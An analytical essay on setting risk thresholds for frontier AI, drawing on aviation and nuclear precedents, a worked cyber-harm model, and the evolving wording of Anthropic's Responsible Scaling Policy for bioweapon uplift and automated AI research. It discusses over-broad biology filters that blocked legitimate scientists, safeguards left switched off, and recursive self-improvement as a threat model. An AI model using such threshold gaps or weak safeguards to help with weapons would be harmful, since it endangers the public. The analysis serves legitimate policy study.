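The process depends heavily on specialists. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), a proposed revision of the American rules, lists an Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee and a System Design and Analysis Harmonization Working Group among the bodies involved. European regulators adopted the working group's changes in October 2003, according to a record held by NIST, the American standards institute. The United States completed its revision only in August 2024, with the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and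 consider comments on it, so outsiders could object, but few passengers could have taken part in a technical dispute about the number of ways an aircraft can fail.

### Nuclear power, coal and driving

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a method for estimating reactor risk before it set a limit on that risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees on a complex engineered system. A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. An event tree works forwards from a first failure to its possible outcomes. With these methods, analysts can use estimates of how often parts such as pumps and valves fail to estimate the probability of a meltdown that has never happened.

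The commission's safety goals followed in 1983. Koessler and colleagues cite them as an example both of setting a limit with public consultation and of judging one industry by another. The regulators compared nuclear power with coal, "the competing form of generating electricity". This seems fair to people who need electricity from somewhere, but it means that the more people coal kills, the more risk a nuclear plant may impose while still comparing well with it.

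The goals also cover both individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles. An average over the larger area could hide a serious danger to people near the plant. Suppose a million people live within 50 miles, 1,000 of them within one mile, and each of the 1,000 faces a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 while everyone else faces none. The average yearly risk across the million people is only one in ten million.

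British nuclear regulators set two limits on the risk of death to a member of the public. They treat a risk above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

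Suppose 1,000 people each face a yearly risk of death of one in 100,000, which falls in the middle band, and a new safety system would halve that risk for 40 years. The system would save 0.2 lives on average (1,000 × 0.000005 × 40). If the regulator values a life at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000. A system that costs £1 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the operator must install the system if it costs up to £1.2 million. The £2 million and the factor of three are therefore value judgements, as are the two limits.

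The ALARP framework goes back to an Act of Parliament, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, while the figures come from regulators. The figures were justified partly on the grounds that people already accept comparable risks in common activities such as driving. But drivers choose to drive and benefit from the journey, whereas someone who lives near a reactor may not have chosen the risk or the benefit. Critics have also called ALARP vague and blamed it for excessive caution and stifling innovation.

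Most regulators seem to have skipped such arguments and copied limits from other industries or countries. Many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. They agree much less about disasters. Koessler and colleagues report a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The first limit was British and covered the transport of dangerous substances, and the second was Swiss and covered fixed installations and tunnels. Some of that 100,000-fold gap may reflect the difference between a national transport system and a single site, but a regulator can evidently set a precise limit that other careful regulators would not accept.

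### Using a risk limit to set capability thresholds

AI lacks the long accident record and the list of ways the product can fail that helped the older industries. The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held a workshop on AI thresholds at the 2025 AI Action Summit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, a summary on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that some participants warned against comparing AI with these industries for these reasons. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

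In most industries, a company estimates the risk of an activity, compares it with a limit and adds safety measures until the estimate falls below it. Koessler and colleagues recommend a less direct use for AI, in which a company derives capability thresholds from a risk limit. American nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to decide what to require of plants in general. Suppose an AI company will accept at most a 0.1 percentage point rise in the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. Its analysts estimate that a model able to guide a novice through acquiring a pathogen would raise that chance by 0.3 points if anyone could use it, but by 0.05 points if only vetted laboratories could. The company would then make that ability a capability threshold and restrict any model that reaches it to vetted laboratories.

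One advantage of this approach is that it measures different risks in a common unit. If a company measures the risks of cyberattacks and biological attacks in expected deaths or dollars, it can check whether it tolerates ten times as much risk from one as from the other. A limit also leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards, so regulators don't have to prescribe measures that may soon be out of date. And a company that states its limit before it estimates the risk can't decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable.

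Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that the last advantage has a drawback. A company that cannot move the limit has more reason to lower its risk estimate. The developer in the earlier example, unable to raise its bar from ten points to fifteen, could instead assume that half as many people will attempt an attack. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors, and that separate assessors judge each stage of an attack so that nobody can easily manipulate the total. This would help, although whoever chooses the assessors would still have some influence over the result.

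Koessler and colleagues consider the poor quality of the estimates the most serious objection. The estimates suffer from a lack of incidents and from divided knowledge. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about terrorists and weak points in a country's defences. Another objection is that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has countless effects that no supplier could foresee or should answer for. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law already limits which consequences a person is responsible for, and that a regulator could do the same by specifying which harms count.

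The objection most relevant to legitimacy is that people will never agree on the value of a life, the interests of future generations or how cautious to be. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make these judgements implicitly each time they release a model. That is a good reason to state the limit, but it doesn't give a company the right to choose it, which is partly why Koessler and colleagues want regulators to take over that decision.

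Even the form of the limit involves choices. A 12-month limit suits a business calendar but could miss a weapon that takes three years to build. Koessler and colleagues also insist on measuring increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

Because the estimates are unreliable, they conclude that risk limits should inform decisions without determining them. Crossing a limit might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. They would even let a company keep a capability threshold that is too lax by its own estimates, if it has good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability has large benefits. This makes statistical sense, but it is risky for governance because it gives companies back some of the discretion that the limit was meant to remove. An outside body would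 at least need to see each exception and the reason for it.

### A worked model of cyber harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to put this kind of risk modelling into practice. They want a minimum threshold that applies to every company and that outsiders can check. For each type of attack they calculate

expected yearly harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus the baseline, the expected harm without it. They add this up over all types of attack and multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public API, through which anyone can use a model that stays on the developer's computers. It is 2 for open weights, which anyone can download and modify,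 and close to zero if only the developer's staff have access.

For ransomware attacks on large companies, the model assumes that there would be 50,000 attempts a year without AI and that half would succeed. Each successful attack costs $4 million, for a total of $100 billion a year. The model assumes that AI adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of these succeed, so the added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model announced in April 2026, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six out of ten attempts.

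The calculation applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts. If existing attackers also used the model and succeeded 60% of the time, total harm would rise from $100 billion to $132 billion, and the harm due to AI would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. Neither figure follows from the test, because the test involved no attackers.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that offering a model like Mythos Preview on a public API would add $67.9 billion of harm a year across ten types of attack. They compare this with $1 billion, a figure they take from California's law on catastrophic AI risks. Under their central assumptions, only internal use falls clearly within the acceptable range. Access for vetted customers might also qualify if audits showed that the vetting and other safeguards worked.

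They repeatedly describe the inputs as illustrative. The number of attacks, the success rates and the release factors are "author-calibrated priors", meaning their own starting estimates, and they say nobody should base a release decision on them without independent validation. They chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion. They also report an unresolved conflict within the model. Multiplying the probabilities of each step in an attack on a large company gives an 8.4% chance of success, about a seventh of the 60% they use.

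The dollar total is also a poor measure of the most advanced abilities. About $50 billion of it comes from phishing, fraud and other common attacks by less skilled criminals. By the paper's calculation, a model that never completed the simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion, nearly 50 times the reference figure. A $1 billion limit therefore could not distinguish Mythos Preview from much weaker models.

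Perhaps for this reason, their proposed threshold doesn't depend on the dollar calculation. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completed the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget and a number of trials chosen in advance. They use a statistical lower bound so that one lucky run will not decide the result, but a single success raises that particular bound above zero, however many trials there are. A model with a true success rate of 5% would cross the threshold about 40% of the time in ten trials and 87% in forty. Choosing the number of trials therefore also means choosing how to balance missed dangers against false alarms.

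### Why biology has no number yet

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but count casualties instead of dollars. They conclude that there isn't enough evidence for a defensible threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that none of the formula's three terms can be observed, whereas cybercrime leaves records of attempts, successes and losses, so better data can correct a bad estimate.

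This gap is more serious because an attack has several steps. An attacker has to plan, acquire the agent, perhaps enhance it, prepare it, deliver it and avoid detection. Suppose the attacker has a 50% chance of planning well and then a one in 10,000 chance of completing everything else. A model that made good planning certain would double the chance of success, but only from one in 20,000 to one in 10,000. If success meant a million deaths, the model would add 50 expected deaths per attempt. That would be 50 extra deaths a year with one attempt a year, or one every two years with one attempt a century, and nobody has the data to say which rate is closer to the truth.

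The later steps may also be easier than they look. If an attacker can try three independent ways to acquire an agent, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27%. Laboratory automation may also gradually replace physical skills with information that a model can supply.

No existing test covers the whole process, has been validated by several organisations and is hard enough that the best models do not already score near the maximum. Anterola and colleagues point to a 2024 study by RAND, an American research institute, in which teams planned attacks with and without a language model. The study found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were, but it scored only whole plans, so it could not show how much AI helped at each stage. Anterola and colleagues therefore specify what evidence a future threshold would need but do not set a number.

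### How much the baseline matters

The $500 billion figure for global cyber harm comes from a 2026 estimate with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. In 2024, the FBI received 859,532 complaints, with reported losses totalling $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure as a lower bound, which is reasonable because many victims never report a crime and most of the world does not report to the FBI.

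Every result in the model is proportional to the baseline. The last three columns of the table show the results of Anterola and colleagues, and the first applies the same scaling to the FBI figure. All amounts are in billions of dollars of added harm per year.

| How the developer releases the model | Baseline $16.6 billion | Baseline $100 billion | Baseline $500 billion | Baseline $1,000 billion |
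|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 4.5 | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public API | 2.3 | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public API with safety filters | 1.3 | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted customers only | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Internal use only | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Each kind of release gets the same verdict in every column, but the amount of protection required varies. To get a public API below $1 billion, safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure on the $500 billion baseline and about 56% on the FBI baseline. A company might reach 56% with ordinary filters and monitoring, but it would probably need strict vetting to reach 98.5%.

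The verdicts are also less secure when two assumptions change together. The model ignores the help AI gives defenders. Anterola and colleagues show that even if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from common attacks, $18.25 billion of added harm would remain on the $500 billion baseline. On the FBI baseline, about $0.6 billion would remain, and a public API would pass. This combination is extreme, and the FBI figure is almost certainly too low for global harm. But someone who wanted a public release to pass could get that result by making two choices that each look like technical details.

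### What analysts can estimate now

Jackson and colleagues draw on a workshop of 22 experts to assess how far such risk models can be trusted. Participants thought many current methods may give only lower bounds on risk, because analysts can model only a few of the ways harm might occur. A regulator can use a lower bound to show that a risk is already too high, but would need an upper bound or a worst-case estimate to show that an AI model is safe, and those are much harder to produce.

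Adding detail to a risk model does not necessarily help. A model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be related, while one with ten has 45. Most current risk models treat the quantities as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If an attack has seven steps and half of all attackers can manage any given step, fewer than 1% get through all seven when success at each step is unrelated to success at the others, but 50% do when the same half can manage every step. Jackson and colleagues warn that fine detail built on weak data can give a false sense of accuracy, and participants favoured combining several weak sources of evidence to estimate at least the order of magnitude.

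Nobody can check these models against outcomes the way insurers check flood models against floods, because the catastrophes have not happened. The baseline will also become harder to measure as criminals adopt AI and attacks without it become rare. Analysts can still test parts of a model, for example by predicting how much an AI system will help novice hackers with a task and then running a trial.

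Rankings are more reliable than estimated amounts. Two models may produce very different estimates of yearly damage but both show that one safeguard prevents more harm than another, which may be all a company needs to decide where to focus its effort. In the table above, the release options stay in the same order even when the baseline changes sixtyfold. This order is not an independent finding, though, because the release factors that produce it are also guesses.

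Some workshop participants thought developers should have to produce at least the basic risk models, which outside evaluators would then challenge using their own information. Jackson and colleagues add that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it. The double change to the cyber model shows why an outside check matters, since a developer could defend each assumption separately and only someone free to recalculate the whole model would notice the combined effect.

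### Whether numbers reveal or hide the judgement

Koessler and colleagues expect risk limits to make explicit the judgements that companies now make implicitly. According to OECD.AI's summary of the 2025 summit workshop, however, participants saw thresholds as "laden with value judgements" and worried that a bias towards quantification can conceal how far this is true of limits stated as probabilities.

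The aviation limit supports both views. The European guidance shows that regulators found the past accident rate reasonable and chose the number of failure conditions, 100, arbitrarily, so readers can dispute either choice. But people usually quote "one in a billion" without the derivation, which makes it look like a scientific finding about safe aircraft. When one regulator copies a limit from another, the reasons may be lost altogether.

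The cyber model's inputs are explicit, so a reader can replace the baseline and see what changes. The judgements in how it compares and adds up harms are less visible. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the $1 billion in the California law applies to a single incident, while they compare it with a yearly total. They give no argument that $1 billion a year is the right amount to tolerate. That amount is 0.2% of the $500 billion baseline but 6% of the FBI figure.

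Adding up the losses is also a value judgement. The phishing component alone consists of about 1.9 million extra successful attacks at $10,000 each. Together they count for more than a power-grid attack that causes $3 billion in losses, although many people would consider the grid attack more frightening and harder to repair. Regulators in other fields often set separate limits for individual deaths and for disasters, which avoids this problem. Measuring harm in dollars also gives more weight to a rich company's large loss than to a smaller loss that ruins a household.

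A number therefore makes the judgement about acceptable risk easier to see than a word like "significant" does, but it can make the choices of unit, baseline and comparison harder to see because they look like part of the calculation. A developer can make these choices more visible by publishing the derivation and the results under rival assumptions. A citizens' panel could then debate whether defence spending and unreported losses should count as harm, knowing that safeguards might have to block about half of the exposure or nearly all of it, depending on the baseline.

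## Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Developers describe the dangerous ability in words because there is too little data to quantify biological risk. Anthropic has published each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, so readers can see how the wording changed as its models improved. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 and announced two weeks later that its most capable model had not crossed it.

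### The wording from 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. A model needed stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, if access to it would substantially raise the risk of someone deliberately causing such a catastrophe. Anthropic measured this increase against a baseline of search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' models from the baseline to prevent a race to the bottom in which developers used one dangerous model to justify the next.

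Since March 2025, the policy has had two thresholds, a lower one for helping amateurs and a higher one for helping skilled teams. The table shows the main changes.

| Version | Who gets the help | How much help | What harm | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Mainly non-state attackers | A substantial increase in risk | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Search engines and textbooks |
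| 2.2 (May 2025), lower | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Significantly help" | Any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Online resources of 2023 |
| 2.2 (May 2025), higher | Moderately resourced state programmes | "Substantially uplift" | The same weapons | The world in 2023 |
| 3.0 (February 2026), lower | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Significantly help" | Chemical or biological weapons with serious catastrophic potential | Not stated |
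| 3.0 (February 2026), higher | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert support | "Significantly help" | Damage far beyond COVID-19 | Not stated |
| 3.4 (July 2026), higher, as revised in May | Well-resourced teams | Replace a world-leading specialist | Consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 |

None of these versions specifies how much help is "significant". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) comes closest. Under it, testers compare what an attacker with funding, up to a year and no specialist training could achieve using the model with what the same attacker could achieve using the online resources of 2023. This defines the attacker and the baseline, but not how large the difference must be. Anthropic admits in a footnote that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. Instead it keeps a confidential list of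 abilities that would call for stronger protections, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Secrecy makes sense because the list could guide an attacker, but it also means that the public cannot see or dispute Anthropic's more definite idea of "significant".

The main text and appendix of version 2.2 word the lower threshold differently. In the main text, a model reaches it by helping people make or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it. In the appendix, help with any one of these is enough. A model that could help only with production would therefore reach the threshold as worded in the appendix but not as worded in the main text.

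Anthropic's example of a "basic technical background" is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. It chose this group because helping them could greatly increase the number of people able to cause such damage. If 20 million people have a suitable degree and one in a million of them would attempt an attack given the ability, there would be 20 attackers. At the same rate, the expected number of attackers among 500 leading specialists is 0.0005. Someone who cared more about the worst possible attack than about the number of attackers might still start with the specialists, as the higher threshold roughly does.

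The comparison with COVID-19 appeared in 2026. The pandemic's official death toll is about seven million, more than a thousand times the lower end of the "thousands of deaths" in the 2023 definition. The pandemic is a familiar but imprecise benchmark. Many of its consequences, such as closed schools and lost output, came partly from governments' responses. People could reasonably disagree about whether an attack that killed 500,000 people and halted world trade for a year would be comparable. A novel weapon that could kill 100,000 people would probably fall short of the higher threshold. The lower one might cover it, although Anthropic labels that threshold "non-novel" weapons.

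### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, although it had not established that the model could significantly help an amateur. Under version 2.2, its staff had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, or Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it. The company expected there might be a substantial period when a model was not demonstrably close to the threshold but nobody could rule out the risk.

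This is a judgement about how bad each kind of error would be. Like OpenAI, Anthropic did not put a number on "rule out". Requiring 95% certainty would imply, by the A/(A + M) rule, that a missed danger is 19 times as bad as needless safeguards. Needless safeguards are also easier to correct. Anthropic can loosen a filter within weeks, but it can't take back advice an attacker has already received or a copy of the model someone has already stolen. So even someone who considers the two errors equally bad has some reason to start with the safeguards and relax them as evidence comes in.

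In February 2026, Anthropic said that the available biology tests could neither exclude a high risk nor prove one, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026). In June and July, it still wrote only that it would "treat" its newest models as having reached the lower threshold. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the June release, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to develop such weapons. In September, Anthropic wrote that it judged a newer model, Mythos 5.1, to have this capability. If Anthropic changed the verb deliberately, a company that waited for a positive finding would have released models without these protections for 16 months.

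The Opus 4 decision does well on most of the philosophical tests. Anthropic let concern about deaths affect how much evidence it required, but did not treat that concern as evidence. It also disclosed that it was acting under uncertainty, and it had set the burden of proof in October 2024, months before the release. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, made the decision without public endorsement.

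The protections themselves are more open to criticism. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to the systems that process the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It argued that mass misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, than from theft by the few employees capable of it. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement in the same month that it first had to meet it.

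OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI presented this as a precaution it had chosen to take, whereas Anthropic's policy required precaution whenever the company could not show that a model was below the threshold. OpenAI also used the tools of 2021 as the baseline for comparing its models, while Anthropic used those of 2023.

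Both companies responded to their doubts with safeguards that let them release their products. Their caution is therefore only weak evidence of how either would act if the safeguards were not ready and the only precaution left was to delay a valuable model.

### What the precaution cost users

ASL-3 protections include classifiers, which are programs that block questions and answers showing signs of weapons work. Vetted users can get exemptions. A biologist whose legitimate question sets off a classifier has to rephrase it, do without an answer or apply for vetting. It is hard to say how often this happened to users of Opus 4, but there is better evidence about a later model.

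In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had additional classifiers that detected whole topics in biology and chemistry and passed the conversation to an older model, Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had relevant safeguards lifted and was at first available only to vetted partners that defend important software. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of biology questions Fable 5 handed over was sometimes "comically" broad.

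Two months later, Anthropic cut these blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic evidently decided that most of the original blocks were not worth the burden on users. It continued to block dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology, so scientists who work on vaccines or poisons still bear much of that burden. The topic filters on Fable 5 went beyond the standard ASL-3 classifiers, so the 85% figure does not show how much Opus 4's users lost.

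Safeguards also have to be running to justify the burden they impose. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the classifiers had been off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this in its risk report and downgraded a verdict from February. Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous users to include an attacker, but the classifiers still protected less than people had reason to believe.

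### The revision of 26 May 2026

The lower threshold has kept most of its wording since 2025, but the higher one has changed substantially. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed the higher threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors make and use weapons capable of doing damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

Since 26 May, a model has met the threshold for novel weapons only if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that a well-resourced team could then use the model to carry out the whole project, from design to deployment, without the help it would otherwise need from one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon now only has to be capable of consequences comparable to those of COVID-19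 or worse.

The revised threshold therefore requires more help from the model but covers less destructive weapons. Anthropic (2026) briefly explains in its update log that the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern".

There is a good case for the new wording. Almost any capable research assistant would significantly help a team of scientists by finding papers, writing code and checking plans, so the old threshold might have been triggered by general usefulness rather than a specific danger. The new wording also defines its terms better: the team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and the baseline is fixed at a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

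The case against the new threshold is that a model might make an attack far more likely without replacing a leading specialist. Suppose a skilled team has a 1% chance of success on its own, 10% with the model and 20% with the specialist. The model would still be below the threshold, even though it makes the team ten times as likely to succeed, because it hasn't replaced the specialist.

Anthropic published the results for Mythos 5 on 9 June, 14 days after the revision. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold, CB-1, but judged that it had not crossed the higher one, CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

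### Whether the old wording would have given the same answer

The timing matters because that last finding closely resembles the old threshold, although the old threshold also required damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The table shows how the two wordings would classify four kinds of model.

| What the model can do for a skilled team | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Help significantly with a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 | Not crossed | Not crossed |
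| Help significantly with a far worse weapon | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Replace the specialist for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Replace the specialist for a far worse weapon | Crossed | Crossed |

Anthropic's findings place Mythos 5 in one of the first two rows. The revision changed the verdict if the model's help extends to weapons far worse than COVID-19, but not if it extends only to weapons on that scale. Anthropic does not say in the card's executive summary how destructive the weapons might be. The old wording also gave a "moderately resourced" team as its example, whereas the finding concerns "well-resourced" actors, who may be able to make more use of a model.

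Anthropic's April assessment of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, offers some evidence that the revision changed little. *CB Threat Models*, a third party's summary, reports that Anthropic found the model had not crossed the threshold under the old wording. It explains that threshold as requiring performance at the level of a world-leading expert or a top research team. This explanation may be the summariser's own. If it was Anthropic's, the May revision put into writing a standard the company was already applying, but Anthropic had already raised the bar by reading "significantly help" as "perform like a world-leading expert".

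There is also some evidence that Mythos 5 is close even to the new threshold. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a page on a personal wiki, describes a tabletop study from the June card in which teams of generalist biologists using the model outperformed teams of specialists. This account is second-hand, a tabletop exercise tests planning rather than laboratory work, and the specialists may not have been among the few hundred best in the world. Still, such a result would be a step towards replacing scarce expertise.

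The published record therefore does not establish whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold. The comparison is also harder because the burden of proof has changed. In 2025, Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold or else act as though the model had crossed it. Version 3.4 replaces this rule with a commitment to discuss in risk reports whether Anthropic believes a model has crossed a threshold.

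If the evidence gave a 30% chance that a model was over the threshold, a company that needed to be 95% sure it was under would treat it as over, while one that asked only which was more likely would report that it was under. Anthropic has not said which standard it used for Mythos 5. But it calls its judgement much less clear than before, so that judgement might well have failed the 2025 test, whichever definition applied.

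### Telling a better definition from a convenient one

A company can benefit from a change that also improves a definition, so the benefit alone doesn't prove a self-interested motive. The most useful evidence would be a record of when Anthropic's staff drafted the new wording and what they then knew about Mythos 5. Only two weeks separated the revision from the release, so they probably had at least some test results. If they had drafted the wording months earlier, the suspicion would be much weaker.

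Anthropic could also apply both definitions to the same evidence and publish both verdicts. Medical researchers who change a trial's main outcome can similarly report the original outcome alongside the new one. If the verdicts matched, it would be clear that the revision hadn't helped Mythos 5. If they differed, the new definition would not necessarily be worse, but Anthropic would have to defend it openly.

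The new definition is better if a shortage of top specialists is what stops well-resourced teams. Biosecurity experts could assess this without knowing how any model had scored. If such teams usually fail for other reasons, such as poor organisation or a lack of practical laboratory skill, a threshold based on replacing the specialist would measure the wrong danger.

Anthropic lowered the required severity from "far beyond" COVID-19 to "comparable". This counts slightly in its favour, because a company that only wanted to avoid the threshold had no need to make that change. But the change may have made little difference to Anthropic if it already knew that Mythos 5 could not replace a specialist.

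How much Anthropic gained by staying below the threshold also matters. Under version 3.4, if a model crosses it, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to advise policymakers. It had already gone some way towards the first by giving Fable 5 extra biology filters, so staying below the threshold may have spared it little work on safeguards. But Anthropic also recommends that the industry keep even well-resourced attackers from stealing or misusing models past this threshold, and its risk reports must address whether it meets that standard. By concluding that a model has not crossed the threshold, the company avoids a question that could be awkward to answer.

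Anthropic's procedures give outsiders little means to resolve such doubts. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk reports and propose changes to the thresholds. The board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report. Otherwise, Anthropic requires such a review only when it has heavily redacted a report on a model past its threshold for automated AI research. A yearly outside review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were sound.

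### Warning levels below the threshold

Later models have remained in the same uncertain area. Anthropic found in July that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, and in September it concluded the same about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that the September conclusion depends heavily on evaluations that need many hours of human work. Such evaluations are hard for anyone else to repeat.

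One proposal is to keep the two thresholds as red lines and add warning levels between them, because it is harder to show that a model has crossed a threshold than to show that it has not. Nobody can ethically test whether a model could help build and use a real weapon from start to finish, so testers have to combine partial results. They need good evidence about every stage to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, but one weak stage is enough to conclude that it has not. If a project has six stages and the testers are 90% sure that the model is good enough at each, they can be only about 53% sure that it is good enough at all six, assuming their doubts are independent.

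A warning level would instead depend on something testers can measure, such as how much faster people complete a difficult stage with the model or how often an expert has to correct its work. The developer would commit in advance to particular safeguards for each level and, if a model reached that level, would have to apply them or justify not doing so.

Anthropic once had something similar. In 2023, it designed its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. The safety buffer between the warning point and the danger point was a factor of six in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. The company planned to test after every fourfold increase, so a model just short of the warning point at one test would still be below the danger point at the next.

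In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It dropped the requirement. The newer proposal partly avoids this problem by letting a developer commit to respond to a test result without knowing exactly how far the model is from the red line. But someone still has to decide which results matter. Even a large reduction, such as cutting a stage from 40 days to 20, will hardly change the chance of an attack if that stage was never what stopped attackers.

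More triggers also mean more false alarms. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of setting off each of six independent tests, it has about a 26% chance of setting off at least one. Requiring a second positive result from the same test would reduce this to about 1.5%, if the repeat is independent. But a test that detects a real danger 80% of the time would then detect it only 64% of the time. It would therefore make sense to respond to the first warning with less disruptive measures, such as closer monitoring, and to reserve broad blocks on biology for stronger evidence.

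Another reason Anthropic gave in 2024 for moving away from tests fixed in advance was that its most accurate tests changed often, and older ones could miss new risks or be too strict. This is a fair objection to writing tests into a policy for several years, but a developer could still fix them for one model at a time. It could deposit the tests and trigger points with a government institute before seeing the results, which would also keep sensitive details from attackers.

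Warning levels might also cover people who fit neither threshold well. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. A trained scientist with an ordinary budget is neither an amateur nor a team with millions of dollars, but a test of how much a model speeds up a difficult stage could include such people directly.

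Developers would still have much to decide under warning levels, but they would have to decide more of it before seeing the results. Anthropic added the biology filters to Fable 5 in June, although it judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, and removed most of the blocks in August. Both decisions may have been sensible, but under warning levels Anthropic would have had to state beforehand what evidence would justify adding or loosening the filters.

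## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is harder for outsiders to check than a weapons threshold, much of which biosecurity experts can judge from outside the company. This is because it concerns how much Anthropic's models speed up the work of building their successors. The evidence consists largely of scores for unreleased models, internal records and the impressions of staff. Anthropic gathers and interprets this evidence, then announces whether the threshold has been crossed.

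The danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more with the next generation. Anthropic fears this could make other threats, such as new weapons, develop very quickly. In August 2026, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In November, it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold.

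### What counts as a doubling

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. For this second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the baseline rate, automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

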